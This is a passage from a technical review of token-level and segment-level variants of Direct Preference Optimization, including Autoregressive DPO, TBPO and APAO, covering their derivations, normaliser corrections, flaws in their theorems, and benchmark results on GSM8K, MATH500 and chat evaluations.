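There is no reference model. With a single random item, the loss is $-\log\sigma(S_m^+-S_m^{(1)})$, a Bradley–Terry comparison of two whole prefixes.

When whole prefixes are scored, differences of 2, −1 and 2 between the log-probabilities of the right item's tokens and those of one random item give running totals of 2, 1 and 3. The right item is ahead at every length, and the weak second token matters less than it would in Autoregressive DPO. Each token also affects every later total, so the weights on the three tokens are 0.436, 0.316 and 0.047 if all prefix lengths count equally. The largest weight is on the first token, which suits beam search because a mistake on that token removes the item immediately.

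Yu and colleagues add these losses to the usual next-token loss and adjust the weight $w_m$ of each prefix length during training:

$$w_m\leftarrow\frac{w_m\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_m}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

Prefix lengths with a high loss gradually gain weight, because one weak step is enough to lose the item. The constant $\eta$ keeps the changes slow. When $\eta$ is 0.0001 and one prefix length's loss stays 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 over 10,000 updates.

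They also prove that lowering the loss improves a guarantee on beam search. They count survival as 1 and failure as 0, and show that the outcome is at least $1-\sum_m e^{\mathcal{L}_m}$. But the losses are always positive, so each exponential is greater than one and the bound is always negative. Since the outcome can't be below 0 anyway, the bound guarantees nothing.

A small change fixes it. If the right item's prefix falls out of the beam, at least one competitor has a higher score, and if that competitor is among the sampled items, $\mathcal{L}_m$ is greater than $\log 2$. The outcome is then at least $1-\sum_m\mathcal{L}_m/\log 2$. This bound is useful when the losses sum to less than 0.69. With random sampling, however, the higher-scoring competitor may well be missing from the sample.

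The experiments used small models of about 10 million parameters and four-token codes. On a dataset of office products, an encoder–decoder model trained with the pairwise loss ranked the right item in the top ten in 6.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% with ordinary training, 5.7% after DPO and 6.3% after S-DPO, a version of DPO with several rejected items. Across four datasets and two types of model, the best version of APAO achieved a relative improvement of 5 to 13% over the best competing method.

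However, a pointwise version, which makes no comparisons, did about as well. It averages the ordinary next-token loss over each prefix and then combines the averages. The first token belongs to every prefix, so it counts for more. If the four prefix lengths have equal weights, the first token has about eight times the weight of the fourth in this part of the loss. On the office dataset, the pointwise version also reached 6.7%, and in the decoder-only model it was slightly ahead of the pairwise version on three of the four datasets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the early tokens more weight.

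Removing the loss for the shortest prefix also did the most harm, and removing it for longer prefixes did progressively less. The pointwise version later went into use on WeChat's official accounts platform, where it raised image clicks per user by 0.9% in a live test.

The case for these losses depends on beam search, but chat models usually sample their tokens. Sampling doesn't discard a prefix just because 20 others are more likely, and the chance of producing a response depends on the product of all its token probabilities. Likely tokens can therefore make up for an unlikely one elsewhere in the response, as they can in DPO's single sum.

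## Correcting for comparisons made after different prefixes

DPO's normaliser cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. It still cancels when a method weights tokens differently, as long as the method makes only one comparison per pair. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, for instance, both responses' scores contain the same prompt-level normaliser, so it cancels. Comparing responses position by position is harder because the normaliser for a next token depends on the prefix as well as the prompt.

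### The term that stays behind

In the derivation of Autoregressive DPO, each prefix reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x,y_{<i})$. Subtracting the rejected side from the chosen side gives

$$r^*(x,y^w_{\le i})-r^*(x,y^l_{\le i})=m_i+\beta\log\frac{Z(x,y^w_{<i})}{Z(x,y^l_{<i})}$$

where $m_i$ is the margin at position $i$. As long as the two responses are identical, the fraction equals one and its logarithm is zero. Once they differ, the last term usually remains, as Zeng and colleagues found with TDPO.

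The pens problem shows how large the term can be. Suppose again that every response with the correct "8" scores 2 and every response with the wrong "6" scores 0.5, with Q-values as the prefix rewards and $\beta$ set to 1. At the full stops just after the digits, the rewards are 2 and 0.5, a difference of 1.5. The full stops don't change either score, so under the optimal model their log-ratios and the margin are all zero, and the leftover term accounts for the entire difference.

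### Setting every normaliser to one

Oi and colleagues get a normaliser of one at every prefix by subtracting $\beta$ times its logarithm from each prefix reward:

$$r^{\circ}(x,y_{\le i})=r^*(x,y_{\le i})-f(x,y_{<i}),\qquad f(x,y_{<i})=\beta\log\sum_{y_i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)\,e^{r^*(x,y_{\le i})/\beta}$$

All candidates for the next token lose the same amount, so their probabilities stay the same, and the leftover term disappears.

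They also claim that this approach preserves the optimal solution of the RLHF objective. They start by splitting a response's reward among its prefixes in any way. The prefix rewards add up to the reward of the whole response, and the reference model's token log-probabilities add up to its log-probability for the whole response. The sum therefore has the same terms as DPO's optimal model, and normalising once over all finished responses gives the RLHF optimum.

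That is correct for a distribution with a single normaliser. However, the next-token distribution that they define earlier has a normaliser at every prefix. Multiplying its probabilities over a whole response gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_{i=1}^{T}Z(x,y_{<i})}$$

The RLHF optimum has the same numerator but divides by $Z(x)$, which is the same for every response. The two distributions agree only if the product of the prefix normalisers is also the same for every response.

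### A test with two tokens

A small case is enough to check whether this condition holds. Oi and colleagues do not include the following calculation, but it uses only their definitions.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at both positions, and $\beta$ is 1. Responses that begin with $a$ have a reward of 2, and the others have a reward of 0. The RLHF optimum multiplies the probability of each response by $e$ to the power of its reward and renormalizes, so the first token is $a$ with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%.

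The table applies the next-token rule to two ways of splitting the reward. In cells with two numbers, the first is for responses that begin with $a$ and the second for those that begin with $b$.

| | Reward credited to the second token | Reward credited to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix reward at position 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Prefix reward at position 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Normaliser at position 1 | 1 | 4.19 |
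| Normaliser at position 2 | 7.39 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Product of normalisers | 7.39 and 1 | 4.19 and 4.19 |
| Chance of beginning with $a$ | 50% | 88% |

When the reward is on the second token, the rule leaves the probability of $a$ at the first position unchanged. At the second position, both candidates after $a$ have a reward of 2, so their probabilities don't change either. The resulting model is therefore identical to the reference model. Classic RLHF also assigns all of its reward at the end.

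Crediting the first token restores the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that the right credit for any token is its advantage. The value at the start is $\log 4.19$, or 1.43. Writing $a$ raises it to 2 and writing $b$ lowers it to 0, so $a$ should get a credit of 0.57 and $b$ a credit of −1.43. The second tokens don't change the value, so their credit is zero.

These rewards already have a normaliser of one everywhere. For every response, they sum to the original reward minus 1.43, and subtracting a constant does not change the optimum. Adding 1.43 back at the first position gives the right-hand column of the table.

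So a suitable split always exists, but an arbitrary one does not preserve the optimum. Each token has to be credited for what it makes possible later, and the original reward alone isn't enough to determine that credit.

Setting the normalisers to one also changes the preference probabilities. For example, when the responses $aa$ and $ba$ are compared with the reward credited to the second token, the rewards at position 2 are 2 and 0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives $aa$ an 88% chance of winning there. The logarithms of the normalisers are also 2 and 0, so subtracting them from the rewards leaves 0 and 0, and the chance falls to 50%. The subtraction does not change the next-token probabilities.

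This can't happen in DPO, because the only shift that leaves the model unchanged depends only on the prompt and cancels between the responses. When the prefixes differ, setting the normaliser to one is an assumption about how the verdicts arise.

Oi and colleagues define their preference model with the shifted reward, so their loss follows from the definition. Training also doesn't require anyone to choose a split. It adjusts the model's log-ratios directly, and these have a normaliser of one because the model's probabilities sum to one. If a judge compared the two responses at every position and the verdicts followed the differences in advantage, the loss could lead to the RLHF optimum. Such a judge would call the full stops in the pens problem a tie, but the inherited labels repeat the verdict on the finished solutions.

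### One normaliser for every state

Training agents to act over several turns raises the same problem, with the conversation so far in place of the prefix. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) penalises drift from the reference model's occupancy measure rather than its policy. The occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. It is a single distribution over all pairs of states and actions, so its normaliser is the same for every state.

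This nearly solves the problem, but each turn adds another copy of the normaliser's logarithm, so subtraction leaves some copies behind when one conversation is longer than the other. The paper therefore normalises each conversation's total by its length. *SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social dialogue, calls that step heuristic and says it lacks a rigorous proof. It instead picks segments with the same number of turns from the two conversations, so that the copies cancel.

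Normalising by length also means that the preference model predicts which conversation has the higher average reward per turn, although the judge may have preferred the one with the higher total. Comparing segments of equal length avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the segments, and the comparison ignores anything outside them.

### Estimating the difference between prefixes

TBPO, the method that Nguyen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, keeps the leftover term and estimates it. Their preference model compares the next tokens of the two responses, given everything written before each:

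$$P(y^w_t\succ y^l_t\mid s^w_t,s^l_t)=\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,y^w_t)-S(s^l_t,y^l_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the prefix before position $t$, and $S$ is a score. The method has two versions, which use different scores.

In TBPO-Q, the score is the Q-value of the token if the reference model writes the rest. The leftover term then gives a corrected margin

$$\tilde m_t=m_t-\beta\log w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{Z(s^l_t)}{Z(s^w_t)}$$

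The weight $w_t$ depends only on the two prefixes. If the chosen response is already ahead, $w_t$ is below one, the corrected margin is larger, and the update to the current tokens is smaller.

This could prevent some of the needless updates that Autoregressive DPO makes. At the full stops in the pens problem, with $\beta$ at 1, $w_t$ is $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, and the corrected margin is 1.5 before training changes the full stops' probabilities. The model therefore already predicts that the chosen side wins 82% of the time, so training doesn't need to make correct punctuation less likely just because it follows a wrong digit.

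But $Z$ is unknown because it depends on the unknown Q-value of every possible next token. Nguyen and colleagues add a small network, called a baseline head, to predict $\log Z$ for the current prefix from the language model's last hidden layer. Training this head doesn't update the language model, so the model doesn't use capacity on the estimate.

TBPO-A uses the advantage as the score instead. Zeng and colleagues had already worked out that this replaces the normaliser with a divergence, so the corrected margin is

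$$\tilde m_t=m_t+\beta D(s^w_t)-\beta D(s^l_t),\qquad D(s)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

TDPO makes the same correction but adds it up over the whole response before a single comparison. TBPO-A applies it separately at each position.

Computing the divergence exactly requires a sum over the vocabulary, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from a token sampled from the reference model. They replace $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and calculate $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is that model's probability for the token divided by the reference model's. For the digit in the pens problem, once training has reached the optimum, the estimate is 0.08 if the sampled token is "8" and 0.45 otherwise. Weighted by the reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these average 0.23, the exact divergence.

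Nguyen and colleagues treat the two versions as different estimates of the same correction, but the formulas don't support this. With $V$ for the value of a prefix if the reference model finishes the text, they imply

$$\log w^{(Q)}_t=\log w^{(A)}_t+\frac{V(s^l_t)-V(s^w_t)}{\beta}$$

The two weights are equal only when the prefixes are equally valuable. At the full stops, the weight in TBPO-Q is 0.22, so it predicts a win with 82% probability. The weight in TBPO-A is 1, so it makes no correction there and predicts a tie.

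### A loss that keeps pushing

TBPO also replaces the logistic loss with a more general one based on ratios. Suppose the chosen token wins 82 of 100 comparisons at some position. The odds of the rejected token winning, $R_{\mathrm{data}}$, are then 18 to 82, or about 0.22. The model's corresponding ratio is $R_\theta=e^{-\tilde m_t}$, and the two match when the corrected margin $\tilde m_t$ is about 1.5.

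A Bregman divergence measures how far apart the two ratios are. For a strictly convex function $h$, it is

$$B_h=h(R_{\mathrm{data}})-h(R_\theta)-h'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\mathrm{data}}-R_\theta)$$

This is the gap between $h$ at the true ratio and a straight line that touches $h$ at the model's ratio. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the ratios are equal. Since the dataset doesn't contain $R_{\mathrm{data}}$, Nguyen and colleagues rewrite the average divergence as a loss that needs only the model's ratio, plus a constant:

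$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta)\Big)\right]$$

One choice of $h$ gives the logistic loss, up to a constant factor. They use another family, $h(R)=\frac{R^{1+\lambda}-R}{s\lambda(\lambda+1)}$, with $\lambda$ set to 0 and $s$ to 4. The fraction is undefined at exactly 0, but in the limit the loss at each position works out to

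$$\tfrac14\big(e^{-\tilde m_t}-\tilde m_t-1\big)$$

The multiplier on the update is then $(1+e^{-\tilde m_t})/4$, before dividing by the number of positions. The table compares it with the multiplier from the logistic loss.

| Corrected margin | Logistic loss | TBPO's setting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.25 |

The updates start at the same strength, but the strength of TBPO's never falls below 0.25. This minimum does no harm if judges see the same pair many times and sometimes disagree, because the opposing updates balance at the correct odds. Most datasets have one verdict per pair, and then the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Nguyen and colleagues trained for a single epoch at a low learning rate, which limits that growth. Their results come from a change of loss as well as a change of preference model.

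### What the optimality theorem needs

Nguyen and colleagues prove that any model minimising the Bregman divergence is the optimal policy. If the divergence is zero, the model's ratio matches the true ratio for every pair of tokens after every pair of prefixes, and those ratios determine the policy.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- The network can represent any policy.
- The data distribution covers every possible pair of prefixes.
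- The correction $w_t$ is exact. In practice it comes from a baseline head or a sampled estimate.
- Preferences between tokens follow the Bradley–Terry model with the chosen score.

The optimal policy in the theorem solves the one-step problem from TDPO, in which the model chooses the current token and the reference model writes the rest. This policy also differs from the RLHF optimum. In the two-token vocabulary, suppose that $aa$ has a reward of 4, $ab$ has a reward of 0, and both responses that begin with $b$ have a reward of 2. The reference model's average reward is 2 after either first token, so the one-step optimum picks $a$ half the time. The RLHF optimum picks $a$ 79% of the time, because it can then make $aa$ more likely than $ab$.

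A more serious difficulty is obtaining $R_{\mathrm{data}}$. The theorem requires the odds that one token beats another after two particular prefixes, but the dataset contains only verdicts on finished responses. To derive the usable loss, Nguyen and colleagues replace an average over comparisons of prefixes with an average over comparisons of finished responses, which assigns the verdict on the whole response to each position.

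This matters more for TBPO-A than for TBPO-Q. If the correct pens solution wins 82 of 100 comparisons, the inherited labels show an 82% win rate at the full stops too. TBPO-Q predicts that rate, but TBPO-A predicts a tie, so training would still push the scores of two harmless full stops apart. Inherited labels therefore suit the Q-value score better, even though the advantage is the better measure of what a single token contributed.

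TBPO-Q's match is exact in this example because the digits determine the final scores. Suppose instead that the reference model's continuations of one prefix score 10 half the time and 0 half the time, while every continuation of another prefix scores 2. The average scores are 5 and 2, so TBPO-Q assumes a 95% win rate for the first prefix. But finished responses from the first prefix would win almost every comparison when they scored 10 and only 12% when they scored 0, or 56% overall. More whole-response data would not bring the labels closer to 95%.

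The second condition, full coverage, also matters. If the data contained many different next tokens after the same prefix, training could separate the prefix's contribution to a win from the token's, because the token probabilities have to sum to one. But in an ordinary preference dataset, most prefixes longer than a few words probably occur only once, and a single verdict isn't enough to tell whether a response won because it was already ahead or because of its next token. If the baseline head learns from the same verdicts, it can lower the loss just by recognising the prefixes of winning responses.

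So whole-response labels can't establish the optimum that the theorem describes, and the case for TBPO depends on how well it works.

### How TBPO performed

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback and compared TBPO with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, TDPO, TIS-DPO and BPO. BPO uses the same Bregman losses as TBPO but compares whole responses. Its code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version.

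The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, then Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, which is one of the six. The last column shows how often the responses to 200 HH-RLHF prompts beat the dataset's preferred response, as judged first by DeepSeek-V3 and then by Llama 3 70B. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Mistral, six tests | Llama, six tests | Llama, GSM8K | HH-RLHF wins, by judge |
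|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.6 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 86.5 and 91.5 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 74.2 | 87.5 and 86.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 and 90.3 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 75.1 | 88.0 and 92.3 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 | 73.2 | – |
| TBPO without the correction | – | 68.4 | 76.2 | – |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 95.5 and 95.5 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 96.0 and 98.0 |

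The gains over the best competing method are about 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.6 for Llama. On GSM8K they are 4 to 5 points, with a standard error of a little over 1 point on each score. Nguyen and colleagues expected the largest gains in reasoning, where one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. In one of their examples, three-quarters of the students in a grade have a desktop computer and 20 don't. The TBPO model started by writing that a quarter of the total is 20 and got 80. The baseline started with "75 − 20 = 55" and got 24.44 students.

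Both judges favoured TBPO on HH-RLHF. Its responses were shorter than those of the other methods, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result. But this test was too easy to separate the methods well. The model with no preference training already won at least 86% of comparisons, and one judge rated it above DPO.

On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions used to test instruction following, TBPO-Q won 73 to 77% of comparisons with DPO, 66 to 68% with TDPO and 70 to 72% with TIS-DPO, depending on the judge. The two judges agreed on only 71% of individual comparisons, although they ranked the methods in the same order.

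In another test with 200 examples, the models summarized Reddit posts, a task that was not in the preference training. TBPO had the highest length-adjusted win rates with both judges and again wrote shorter text.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. Over 100 prompts, TBPO had higher entropy than the DPO-style methods, and its answers to the same prompt overlapped less with each other. Its answers also had a higher proportion of distinct words, but that proportion tends to rise when responses are shorter, and TBPO's responses were shorter on the other tasks. TIS-DPO had the lowest entropy and the most repetition.

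Nguyen and colleagues also claim better training stability. In their closest test of this, they swapped the labels on 10% of the training pairs. TBPO's average on the six tests fell by 2.9 points, to 67.5 for TBPO-Q and 67.6 for TBPO-A, slightly below TDPO's average with clean labels. They did not train the other methods on the swapped labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether TBPO tolerates noise better than those methods.

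TBPO takes moderately longer to train than DPO. On the same four GPUs, training took 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO, 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A and 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q. TIS-DPO took 5 hours 40 minutes because it has to train two extra models first.

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Oi and colleagues compared TBPO with Autoregressive DPO. The closest substitute for Autoregressive DPO is TBPO with $w_t$ fixed at one, which also compares tokens position by position and ignores the difference between prefixes. But it uses a different loss, averages over positions and stops at the end of the shorter response.

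That version scored 68.4 on Llama's six tests, about 2 points above DPO, and the correction added another 2 points, roughly half of TBPO's advantage over DPO. This is encouraging for correcting for prefixes, but it's from one model. The near-tie between TBPO-Q and TBPO-A is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because the two versions make different corrections whenever one response is already ahead. Either the estimated corrections are much more alike than the exact ones, or the benefit doesn't depend on the correction being accurate.

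## How the size of the compared unit changes the result

TBPO compares two responses token by token. Autoregressive DPO lets the size of the compared unit vary, from a single token to a phrase, a sentence or half of a response.

Oi and colleagues distinguish two lengths. The token length of a response is its number of tokens. The feedback length is its number of units, where a unit is a stretch of text that the loss compares as one piece. When someone reads a whole answer and gives one verdict, the feedback length is one, however many tokens the answer has. DPO takes this feedback length of one from RLHF, and Oi and colleagues suggest that this unstated choice led most later methods to keep the sum inside the log-sigmoid.

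Write $S_i$ for the sum of the token log-ratios in unit $i$, and $T'$ for the feedback length. The general loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T'}\log\sigma\big(\beta S^w_i-\beta S^l_i\big)\right]$$

A gain on one token can offset a drop on another token in the same unit, but not in a different unit. The loss function is DPO when the whole response is one unit, and it is most fine-grained when each token is its own unit.

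The earlier pair, with margins of 2, −1 and 2, had a loss of 0.049 under DPO and 1.567 with a comparison at every token. If the first two tokens form one unit, the margins are 1 and 2 and the loss is 0.44. The weight on the weak second token is then 0.27, compared with 0.05 for DPO and 0.73 for single tokens.

### Two ways to cut a response

The fixed-window scheme puts $k$ tokens in each unit. It first pads the shorter response to the length of the longer one, so longer pairs have more units. The other scheme cuts every response into $m$ parts that are as equal as possible. With a token length of $T$, the $i$-th part contains

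$$\left\lfloor\frac{iT}{m}\right\rfloor-\left\lfloor\frac{(i-1)T}{m}\right\rfloor$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding down. Here are both schemes for a 12-token response paired with a 20-token one.

| Scheme | Units in the 12-token response | Units in the 20-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of 5 tokens | 5, 5, 2 plus 3 padding, 5 padding | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 5 units per response | 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

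The second scheme avoids padding, but when a long and a short solution open with the same sentence, it can put a shared token in different units. DPO's upward and downward pushes on that token cancel exactly, whereas under this scheme they cancel only while the two units have the same weight.

Another problem appears when $m$ is larger than the number of tokens. Cutting the same two responses into 60 units leaves 32 units empty on both sides, and these add only a constant to the loss. In 24 more, there is a token from one response and nothing from the other, so the token is treated much as if it were compared with padding. Only four units contain a token from each response.

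Oi and colleagues use 256 units in their main experiments. Their definition requires at least one token per unit, but they don't explain how they handle responses with fewer than 256 tokens. The DPO models' answers on GSM8K had average lengths of 258 to 391, but they don't say whether these are tokens or characters. If they are characters, most answers probably had far fewer than 256 tokens. The settings with 128, 256 and 512 units would then all be close to single-token comparisons, and would differ mainly in which tokens are paired.

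### Results in mathematics

Oi and colleagues trained four base models on GSM8K and tested them on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Most runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, with $\beta$ at 1 and three passes over the data. They applied the same change to cDPO, which weights the tokens of rejected solutions, and called the result cADPO. The table gives accuracy in percent, with both new methods using 256 units.

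| Model and test | DPO | Autoregressive DPO | cDPO | cADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 64.37 | 68.08 | 67.90 | 68.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 77.03 | 78.32 | 77.18 | 78.85 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH500 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B, GSM8K | 86.96 | 88.10 | 90.98 | 91.74 |
| Qwen-3-8B, MATH500 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
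| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 67.78 | 69.98 | 72.90 | 73.54 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 32.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 35.4 |

Moving the sum outside the log-sigmoid improved every score. The paper credits cADPO with the best results, and it did score highest in six of the eight rows. In the other two, MATH500 with Llama and with Gemma, plain Autoregressive DPO did better.

Over three training runs, the standard deviations for DPO and Autoregressive DPO were 0.06 to 0.29 points on GSM8K and 0.20 to 0.73 on MATH500. These figures leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test problems. For Llama, this uncertainty gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH500. Llama's 3-point gain on MATH500 amounts to 15 problems. Both methods answered the same problems, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than they would be with separate test sets.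 Llama's gain on GSM8K looks real, while several of the other gains could be small or partly due to chance.

The paper gives no mathematics scores for the models before preference training, so a reader can't tell how much either method improved them or whether DPO made some of them worse.

The advantage also held in other set-ups. Llama-3-70B scored 89.23% on GSM8K with Autoregressive DPO and 88.10% with DPO. When Oi and colleagues trained all of Llama-3-8B's weights, they reported 67.32% for Autoregressive DPO and 64.37% for DPO. However, the DPO scores in that comparison match the LoRA scores to two decimal places on both tests, so Oi and colleagues may have reused them.

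### Which unit sizes worked

In the next table, each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH500.

| Units | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per response (DPO) | 64.37 / 18.0 | 77.03 / 39.8 | 86.96 / 53.8 | 67.78 / 32.0 |
| 2 per response | 64.29 / 19.6 | 76.88 / 40.2 | 87.95 / 53.8 | 68.61 / 33.4 |
| 128 per response | 66.72 / 18.2 | 77.63 / 41.0 | 89.16 / 54.6 | 69.83 / 33.6 |
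| 256 per response | 68.08 / 21.0 | 78.32 / 41.2 | 88.10 / 55.4 | 69.98 / 33.4 |
| 512 per response | 67.32 / 19.0 | 77.94 / 40.0 | 88.02 / 54.0 | 70.36 / 34.4 |
| 8-token windows | 64.97 / 18.2 | 76.88 / 40.0 | 87.79 / 54.2 | 68.39 / 32.0 |
| 4-token windows | 66.26 / 17.4 | 77.41 / 40.8 | 88.48 / 54.2 | 68.23 / 32.0 |
| 2-token windows | 66.57 / 18.6 | 77.63 / 41.2 | 88.25 / 54.2 | 70.05 / 33.6 |
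| Single tokens | 66.41 / 18.0 | 78.09 / 39.8 | 88.48 / 54.4 | 70.36 / 34.8 |

Among windows of four tokens or fewer, only two-token windows beat DPO in all eight cases, although Oi and colleagues report that all these sizes consistently beat it. On MATH500, four-token windows scored below DPO for Llama and tied with it for DeepSeek, and single-token windows tied with it for Llama and Gemma. Using 128 or more units per response did beat DPO in every case, as the paper reports, though sometimes by a single problem.

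They also describe a drop in performance with two units per response, and suggest that such cuts are arbitrary. Llama's GSM8K score dropped by one problem and Gemma's by two, so the result is more accurately called a draw. With 16 units, Qwen scored 87.26% on GSM8K, still slightly ahead of DPO, but fell behind it on MATH500 with 52.4%.

Small units usually help, but the best size varies by model. Llama does best with 256 units and DeepSeek with single tokens. The paper doesn't mention a separate validation set for choosing the size, and if the size was chosen by test score, the reported gain is exaggerated.

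### Results in chat

For chat, Oi and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to choose the winners and losers.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | Autoregressive DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
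| AlpacaEval 2, plain | 25.3 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 41.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The first three rows are win rates in percent. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Each length-controlled score has a standard error of about 0.8, so the 5.5-point lead over DPO on that measure is clear. The leads on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are about as large as the error in a difference between two scores, so they are weak evidence.

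The comparison with SimPO depends on the number of units. The paper's main setting uses 256 units, but the 45.8% result comes from 128. With 256, the length-controlled win rate was 44.6%, just below SimPO's 44.7%, and the plain win rates were equal. SimPO makes only one comparison per pair, so a method doesn't need many comparisons to reach this level.

### Longer answers and training time

Oi and colleagues describe Autoregressive DPO's answers as slightly longer than DPO's. This fits Llama, whose average answer length on GSM8K rose from 318 to 343, but not Gemma, whose average rose from 391 to 519 on GSM8K and from 895 to 2,192 on MATH500. In two of the eight cases, the answers became shorter.

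Comparing every prefix may encourage a model to spell out its reasoning. For Gemma on MATH500, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points while the answers became almost two and a half times as long. Some answers may have failed to stop, but checking this would require the distribution of lengths rather than just the average.

Answers were usually shorter with cADPO than with cDPO. On MATH500, for example, Llama's average answer length fell from 1,860 to 847. Moving the sum outside therefore doesn't always make answers longer.

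Training time hardly changed. Training Llama on GSM8K took 2,202 seconds with DPO and 2,327 seconds (5.7% longer) with the slowest version of Autoregressive DPO. The version with one unit, which is mathematically the same as DPO, took 32 seconds longer than DPO, so part of the difference comes from noise or a detail of the code.

### Better comparisons, or just a longer push?

At the same $\beta$, a loss with more units updates the model for longer and can move it further from the reference model. That alone might explain the better scores.

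The chat results fit this explanation well. The middle column below gives the weight on each token if a total margin of 10 is spread evenly across the units. The margin is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't report the margins reached in training.

| Units per response | Weight at a total margin of 10 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.00005 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 0.007 | 41.0% |
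| 16 | 0.35 | 44.1% |
| 128 | 0.48 | 45.8% |
| 256 | 0.49 | 44.6% |
| 512 | 0.50 | 44.7% |

The win rate rises and levels off where the weight does. Consistent with this, the gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses grew as the units got smaller, in both cutting schemes and in both chat and mathematics. For Llama, the advantage over DPO on GSM8K was also larger at the highest LoRA rank tested (4.4 points) than at the lowest (2.3 points), where the added matrices gave the model less freedom to change.

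Oi and colleagues did vary $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets DPO move further too. These are the GSM8K results.

| Model | DPO at β = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | Autoregressive DPO at β = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.47, 64.37, 63.91 | 68.61, 68.08, 64.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.71, 77.03, 75.82 | 78.85, 78.32, 77.48 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.87, 86.96, 86.73 | 88.10, 88.10, 88.70 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 66.94, 67.78, 67.63 | 70.05, 69.98, 69.22 |

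DPO's best score is below Autoregressive DPO's best score for every model, so a slightly high $\beta$ of 1 doesn't fully explain why DPO was behind. Halving $\beta$ improved DPO for Gemma and Qwen but made it worse for Llama and DeepSeek, which suggests that DPO's problem wasn't just that it needed to move further from the reference model. The paper's remark that the advantage is largest at small values of $\beta$ is true for Llama and DeepSeek, but for Gemma and Qwen the advantage is largest at 1.5.

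The range of $\beta$ tested is much too narrow to settle the matter, though. If two responses each fill 100 units and the margin is spread evenly across them, DPO would need a $\beta$ 100 times smaller, 0.01 instead of 1, for its weight to fall as slowly as the finer loss's weight. The lowest value tested was 0.5, five times the 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues usually used.

A fair test would train both methods over a wide range of $\beta$, measure each model's divergence from the reference model on text it generates, and compare accuracy at equal divergence. If Autoregressive DPO were still more accurate, the advantage would be due to the smaller units. Oi and colleagues don't report this divergence. Shuffling the units before pairing them would also test whether matching by position helps, because the number of comparisons would stay the same.

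### Sentences with their own scores

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) had already put a sum over units outside the log-sigmoid. Its units are sentences, which GPT-4 rates for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. A weighted average combines the five ratings into one score.

The paper contains two losses. The first multiplies each sentence's log-ratio by its score and keeps everything inside one log-sigmoid. The final version compares sentences in pairs:

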